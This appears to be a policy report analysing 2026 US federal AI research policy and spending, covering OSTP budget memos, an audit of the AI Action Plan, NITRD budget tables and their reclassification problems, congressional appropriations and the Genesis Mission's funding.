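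Kratsios and Vought (2026) issued the fiscal 2028 memo, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, on July 21, 2026. It was an annex to *Science: A New Golden Age*, an OSTP report on American science as a whole, and contained directives to carry out the report's recommendations. These included supporting individual scientists rather than "legacy institutions" and relying less on slow peer review by consensus, according to the White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026). Such changes could affect AI researchers as much as a list of AI topics would, since they determine who gets grants and how quickly.

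A third document, the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), deals with defense. Congress requires OSTP to submit a science strategy after each new National Security Strategy, and this one met that requirement in August. It makes AI and autonomy one of three priority areas for advantage on the battlefield, alongside undersea and space technology. An appendix lists 15 critical technology areas, and Stan counted 12 subfields under AI and autonomy. Those subfields do not include open-weight AI, although the AI Action Plan had called open models strategically valuable a year earlier. The strategy's lists are not meant to be complete, so the omission does not necessarily mean that policy has changed.

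The budget memos probably influence agencies more than a strategic plan would, because OMB's director signs them and OMB then reviews agencies' budget requests. Unlike with a strategic plan, an agency that ignores a memo may have to explain itself to the office that decides what goes into the president's budget.

The memos are still a poor substitute for the plan that Congress required. Each memo covers all of federal science for one fiscal year, while the strategic plan was supposed to cover only AI over the next three to five years. The Act's requirement for goals and metrics also does not apply to the memos.

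### How much of the AI Action Plan agencies have carried out

The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, audited the plan's 103 recommendations in *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), counting only publicly verifiable progress as of August 27, 2026. It found that the administration had completed a public output for seven recommendations and partly carried out 54, and that work was in progress on another nine. The remaining 33 were "not publicly verifiable", but not necessarily abandoned, because some of the work may be internal or classified.

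In research, NSF announced a $400 million network of automated laboratories, of which it will pay $380 million. In January, the House committee's staff had described a program of up to $100 million. The National AI Research Resource has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, but NSF launched its pilot in 2024, so not all of that support resulted from the Action Plan.

On AI safety, the audit mostly describes model testing. CAISI published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and worked with Britain's AI Security Institute on a preliminary assessment of how well a third, Kimi K3, can hack. The auditors could not tell from public records how agencies use the results. They do not discuss the DARPA program on interpretability, control and robustness. Evaluations can show that a model is dangerous or easily attacked, but the Action Plan also called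 for basic research into why models behave as they do.

The Wilson Center found the most progress where an agency could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document, and less where the recommendation required construction, money from Congress or long cooperation between agencies. The strategic plan should have been one of the easier cases, because OSTP can publish it without new legislation or construction and had the public's comments by the end of May 2025. Getting many agencies to agree on a text may have slowed it down, though the 2016 task force agreed on one in about four months.

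### Congress considers renewing the 2021 law

The National AI Initiative Act does not expire until 2031, but the House Science Committee has begun to consider renewing it. On January 14, 2026, the committee's research subcommittee held a hearing on the AI Action Plan, partly to prepare for a reauthorization bill. Kratsios was the only witness. The staff's questions for the hearing included how OSTP was coordinating the agencies and what Congress should add to the plan.

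According to the Wilson Center, Kratsios reduced the plan to three priorities in his testimony: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology. Research was not among them, so members could reasonably ask whether OSTP regards the strategic plan as urgent, although it was not yet overdue in January.

The committee's staff connected the Action Plan to several bills that Congress had already considered. The CREATE AI Act would give the National AI Research Resource a permanent basis in law, and the AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024 would have authorized a federal center, similar to CAISI, to evaluate AI systems. A legal basis could matter because the Commerce Secretary renamed the AI Safety Institute to CAISI and changed its duties in June 2025.

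On February 26, 2026, Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced a bill on AI standards and research with one Republican and two Democratic cosponsors. The bill, *To establish artificial intelligence standards, metrics, and evaluation tools* (U.S. Senate, 2026), went to the Commerce Committee.

The Wilson Center proposed that Congress require a regular public report on all 103 recommendations. Such a report would make it harder for the administration to let one lapse unnoticed. But OSTP appears to have missed the strategic plan's legal deadline, so Congress may need to attach money or some other consequence to a new reporting requirement.

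## How NITRD counts federal AI research spending

NITRD's budget supplement adds up what federal agencies spend on AI research. The latest edition, the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (May 2026), lists an estimated $4.2 billion for fiscal 2025 and a presidential request of $2.8 billion for fiscal 2026. Agencies produce these figures by sorting their own research into categories, and changes in how they sort it can move the total by hundreds of millions of dollars.

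### Twelve areas, with AI money in all of them

Each agency divides its computing research budget among 12 program component areas, one of which is AI. It counts each program's money under the area that matches the program's main subject, and the 12 areas add up to NITRD's total.

Counting only spending in the AI area would miss AI work inside programs that are mainly about something else, such as robotics or medical data. Agencies therefore also report how much of the money in the other 11 areas supports AI. NITRD adds that amount to spending in the AI area to get its total for AI research. The amount is already part of NITRD's overall total, so adding it there would count it twice.

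The table shows all 12 areas in millions of dollars.

| Program component area | 2025 estimated | 2026 requested | AI part of 2026 request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial intelligence | 2,357.4 | 1,834.0 | 1,834.0 |
| High-capability computing infrastructure and applications | 1,894.1 | 1,429.8 | 153.1 |
| Large-scale data management and analysis | 1,866.4 | 1,073.4 | 416.7 |
| Electronics | 905.5 | 1,071.3 | 2.3 |
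| Communication networks | 1,224.0 | 572.2 | 41.0 |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 833.8 | 502.9 | 65.6 |
| Human interaction with computers | 715.4 | 367.0 | 97.1 |
| Research toward new high-capability computers | 488.3 | 282.0 | 77.3 |
| Robotics and autonomous systems | 427.9 | 278.7 | 26.3 |
| Software quality and productivity | 338.1 | 178.3 | 53.6 |
| Education and workforce | 327.9 | 151.0 | 42.6 |
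| Networked physical systems | 252.2 | 91.5 | 13.1 |
| Total | 11,631.1 | 7,832.1 | 2,822.8 |

The distinctions between areas can be subtle. In the fiscal 2025 supplement, the National Science and Technology Council listed agencies' work on machine vision and machine learning as examples of AI, and their work on robots as an example of robotics. Chips that imitate the brain go under AI if their designers optimized them for neural networks, but under high-capability computing if they are for general use. Cybersecurity research belongs in the AI area only if it addresses security problems unique to AI.

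### Actual, estimated and requested money

Each supplement covers three fiscal years, each of which begins in October of the previous calendar year. In the fiscal 2026 edition, the "actual" figures for 2024 are final budget authority, which is the legal permission to commit money to grants and contracts, not the amount agencies had paid out. The "estimated" figures for 2025 come from the appropriations that Congress enacted, and the 2026 figures are what the president requested.

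In millions of dollars, the results were:

| | 2024 actual | 2025 estimated | 2026 requested | Change, 2025 to 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI area | 2,237.0 | 2,357.4 | 1,834.0 | −22% |
| AI in the other areas | 1,674.3 | 1,833.9 | 988.8 | −46% |
| All AI | 3,911.3 | 4,191.3 | 2,822.8 | −33% |
| NSF's AI research | 824.9 | 890.1 | 516.7 | −42% |
| NIH's AI research | 1,270.1 | 1,264.9 | 748.2 | −41% |
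| DARPA's AI research | 322.3 | 323.9 | 241.8 | −25% |
| All NITRD | 11,218.1 | 11,631.1 | 7,832.1 | −33% |

Funding for AI and for computing research as a whole falls by the same proportion, so AI stays at about 36 percent of the total. NSF and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) account for roughly two thirds of the AI decrease.

NSF requested 25 percent less for research whose main subject is AI and 69 percent less for AI work inside its other computing programs. NIH requested about 41 percent less for each kind. DARPA also requested less for AI, but its request for all computing research rose by 8 percent because it wanted $270 million more for electronics.

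### How the sorting changes the total

The two latest supplements give different figures for AI research in fiscal 2024. The November 2024 edition lists $2,977.5 million, plus $35.7 million in supplemental funding. The May 2026 edition lists $3,911.3 million, 30 percent more than those two amounts combined.

Some of the increase may be real, since the first figure came from newly enacted appropriations and the second from final budget authority. But between the two editions, the 2024 figure for all NITRD research rose by only about $670 million, or 6 percent, while the AI figure rose by about $900 million. Most likely, agencies began to count more of their existing research as AI. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, is listed with $10 million of AI research for 2024 in the first edition and $47 million in the second. The later supplement does not explain the difference.

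In the November 2024 supplement, AI makes up 30.5 percent of NIH's spending on large-scale data in each of the three years. In the May 2026 supplement, it makes up 40.3 percent in all three years. A count of individual projects would be unlikely to produce such steady shares. NIH probably multiplies its spending in each area by a fixed percentage, and it appears to have raised the percentage for data. For 2024 alone, that change would add about $130 million to NIH's reported AI research spending, even if no new research took place.

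Agencies also make mistakes when they report their data. The fiscal 2025 supplement attributes part of an apparent $37.8 million increase in the Defense Department's network research to such a mistake by the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

This problem extends beyond NITRD. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) found in *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026) that agencies differ in what they treat as research. NASA, for instance, may include operating expenses in accounts it generally describes as supporting research. CRS concluded that such differences limit comparisons between agencies. NITRD's tables are therefore more useful for following one agency over time, provided its method has not changed, than for ranking agencies.

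### Why the 2026 request is so much lower

The National Science and Technology Council gave two main reasons for the fall from 2025 to 2026. One was that final spending tends to exceed requests in high-priority fields such as computing, as agencies receive and fund more proposals. The other was that agencies were looking for savings and greater efficiency.

The first reason cannot explain much of the 33 percent fall in NITRD's total, because past requests were close to the later figures. The final figure for 2024, $11.2 billion, was about 3 percent above the request. The 2025 estimate was 4 percent, or about $452 million, above the request. Most of that difference came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which had no entry in the 2025 request but $416 million in the estimate, nearly all for wireless research.

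The first reason seems to fit AI better. The latest AI figures for 2024 and 2025 are each about 26 percent above the original requests. But they come from the May 2026 supplement, in which agencies appear to have used a broader definition of AI. In the previous supplement, enacted AI funding for 2024 was slightly below the request.

It is fairer to compare one request with another. The request for all NITRD research fell 30 percent, from $11,179.4 million in 2025 to $7,832.1 million in 2026. Most of the fall was therefore a real proposed cut. The AI request fell less, by 15 percent, from $3,316.1 million to $2,822.8 million, but this probably understates the cut because the 2026 figure seems to include work that agencies did not previously call AI.

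As for the second reason, the supplement does not identify any AI program that an agency could run more cheaply or any duplicate project that it could close. NIH's 41 percent cut to AI matches the cut the president proposed for NIH's research as a whole, so it probably did not result from a review of AI projects. According to CRS, NSF expected the request to reduce the share of competitive proposals it could fund from 26 percent to 7 percent, so the savings would come mainly from supporting less research.

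The previous supplement was more informative because the National Science and Technology Council explained agencies' changes of more than $10 million separately. For example, it attributed a $32.8 million decrease in DARPA's AI research to the completion of several programs, including the security program GARD. The 2026 edition replaced these explanations with a single paragraph.

### What Congress provided for 2026

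Congress rejected most of the proposed cuts. CRS found that the regular appropriations Congress enacted in January and February 2026 gave each of five large research agencies more than the president had requested. NSF received $8.75 billion, more than twice the request of $3.9 billion and 3 percent less than in 2025. NIH received $47.5 billion, $19.6 billion above the request and 1 percent more than in 2025. Congress kept the Defense Department account that includes DARPA at about $35.2 billion.

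These totals cover whole agencies and accounts, so they do not show how much went to AI. But if NSF and NIH kept AI's share of their budgets near its 2025 level, they had about as much for AI research in 2026 as in 2025. The proposed 33 percent cut almost certainly did not happen as written.

Agencies' actual spending can also differ from their appropriations. CRS warned that terminated grants, frozen funds and staff reductions could affect how agencies used their 2026 money. In July 2026, members of the House Science Committee asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants and about large differences between planned and actual allocations. He said he did not know the details (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). If NITRD keeps its current reporting schedule, actual AI spending for 2026 will first appear in the fiscal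 2028 supplement.

The supplement's late publication makes the spending harder to follow. President Trump sent his 2026 budget to Congress on May 2, 2025, but the supplement appeared a year later, when more than half of fiscal 2026 was over. By then it was too late for Congress to use it in deciding that year's budget. According to a footnote, the request may not match final spending, but the tables omit the appropriations that Congress had enacted months earlier.

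The delay also weakens the council's statement that the AI request supports the priorities of the AI Action Plan. The administration released that plan in July 2025, more than two months after sending Congress the budget. The request may agree with the plan, but agencies could not have written the request in response to it.

### What the count leaves out

The count excludes what companies spend on their own AI research. It also has no budget line for the National Security Agency or IARPA, although both take part in NITRD. It therefore leaves out publicly announced programs, such as IARPA's TrojAI, as well as classified research.

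The supplement has no separate line for AI safety. The closest category is "security and resilience of AI systems", one of six research topics in the AI area's description. It includes making AI systems easier to interpret, control and steer, countering AI-driven cyberattacks, and protecting models from manipulation. The supplement does not give an amount for any of the six topics, so readers cannot tell how much would go to interpretability or control.

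Adding up spending on safety research from the tables would also be hard because the research could fall under several areas. A project on whether people can supervise an AI system might count as AI, human interaction or robotics, depending on the agency and the program that paid for it.

The previous supplement's explanations of budget changes showed that particular agencies planned safety-related work, and the 2026 edition contains nothing comparable. The National Nuclear Security Administration wanted $30 million more to build computing facilities for testing commercial and open-source AI systems, including with simulated attacks. The Energy Department wanted $28.8 million more for AI, partly for research on trustworthy systems. These amounts were increases, sometimes for several purposes, so they don't show how much the agencies planned to spend on safety in total.

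The 2026 edition also has less detail on the National AI Research Institutes, a network of research centers that NSF leads. The previous edition listed each agency's contribution and a total request of $72.3 million for 2025. The new edition refers readers to an NSF web page instead, although one of the report's stated purposes is to report to Congress on the institutes' progress.

### The Genesis Mission's $5 billion

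A much larger figure for federal AI research, more than $5 billion, appeared in July 2026, two months after the supplement. It was for the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The Energy Department leads the program, which aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes commitments from more than 15 agencies to research awards, funding opportunities, scientific datasets and research facilities.

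This figure and the $2.8 billion request measure different things, so comparing them could misleadingly suggest that AI research had nearly doubled within months. They are not directly comparable for three main reasons.

Kratsios told the House Science Committee that the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, according to Kovac. Many of these agencies already report to NITRD. The Institute for Progress's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* found that most of the Energy Department's early Genesis funding came from its regular annual appropriations, including money for work it already supported. If the department also reported that work to NITRD, adding the Genesis and NITRD figures would count the same money twice.

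NITRD's request covers one fiscal year, while the Genesis commitments cover several. Skinner reported that the Defense Department expected to commit more than $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in 2027. The Energy Department's awards include $60 million for nuclear energy over three years, according to the trade publication GovCon Wire. The White House did not break down the $5 billion by year or agency.

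NITRD counts research on computing, while Genesis applies AI to other sciences. Genesis projects include finding causes of childhood cancer, designing parts for nuclear weapons and analyzing data from space telescopes. Some of this work would count as AI research under NITRD's rules, but building a laboratory or assembling a medical dataset might not.

The Defense Department's Genesis pledge for 2027 alone is about twice the $636 million that the department, including DARPA, requested for all AI research in 2026. The department may be planning a very large increase in AI spending, but it said its Genesis investments also cover quantum computing and biotechnology, so much of the pledge could fall outside NITRD's AI total.

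Private contributions also do not belong in NITRD's count. In October 2026, companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to a consortium that supports the Genesis Mission (Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Credits let researchers use a company's products, but agencies cannot spend them on salaries or equipment.

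Genesis could also grow at the expense of other research. It began without a defined budget, and Kratsios said in July that overall federal research funding was set to decline in 2027. Liu (2026), in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, had already described budget cuts at the agencies leading Genesis as a threat to its goals. In the Energy Department's 2027 request, fusion was the only science division with a proposed increase in research funding, according to AIP. Zhang reported that Darío Gil, who leads Genesis, disputed reports in November that his office was diverting research funds to it.

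NITRD could help settle that dispute by asking agencies to mark their Genesis spending within the 12 areas, much as they already mark AI spending outside the AI area. Congress could then see, for each year, how much of the $5 billion was new and which research had lost money to pay for it.
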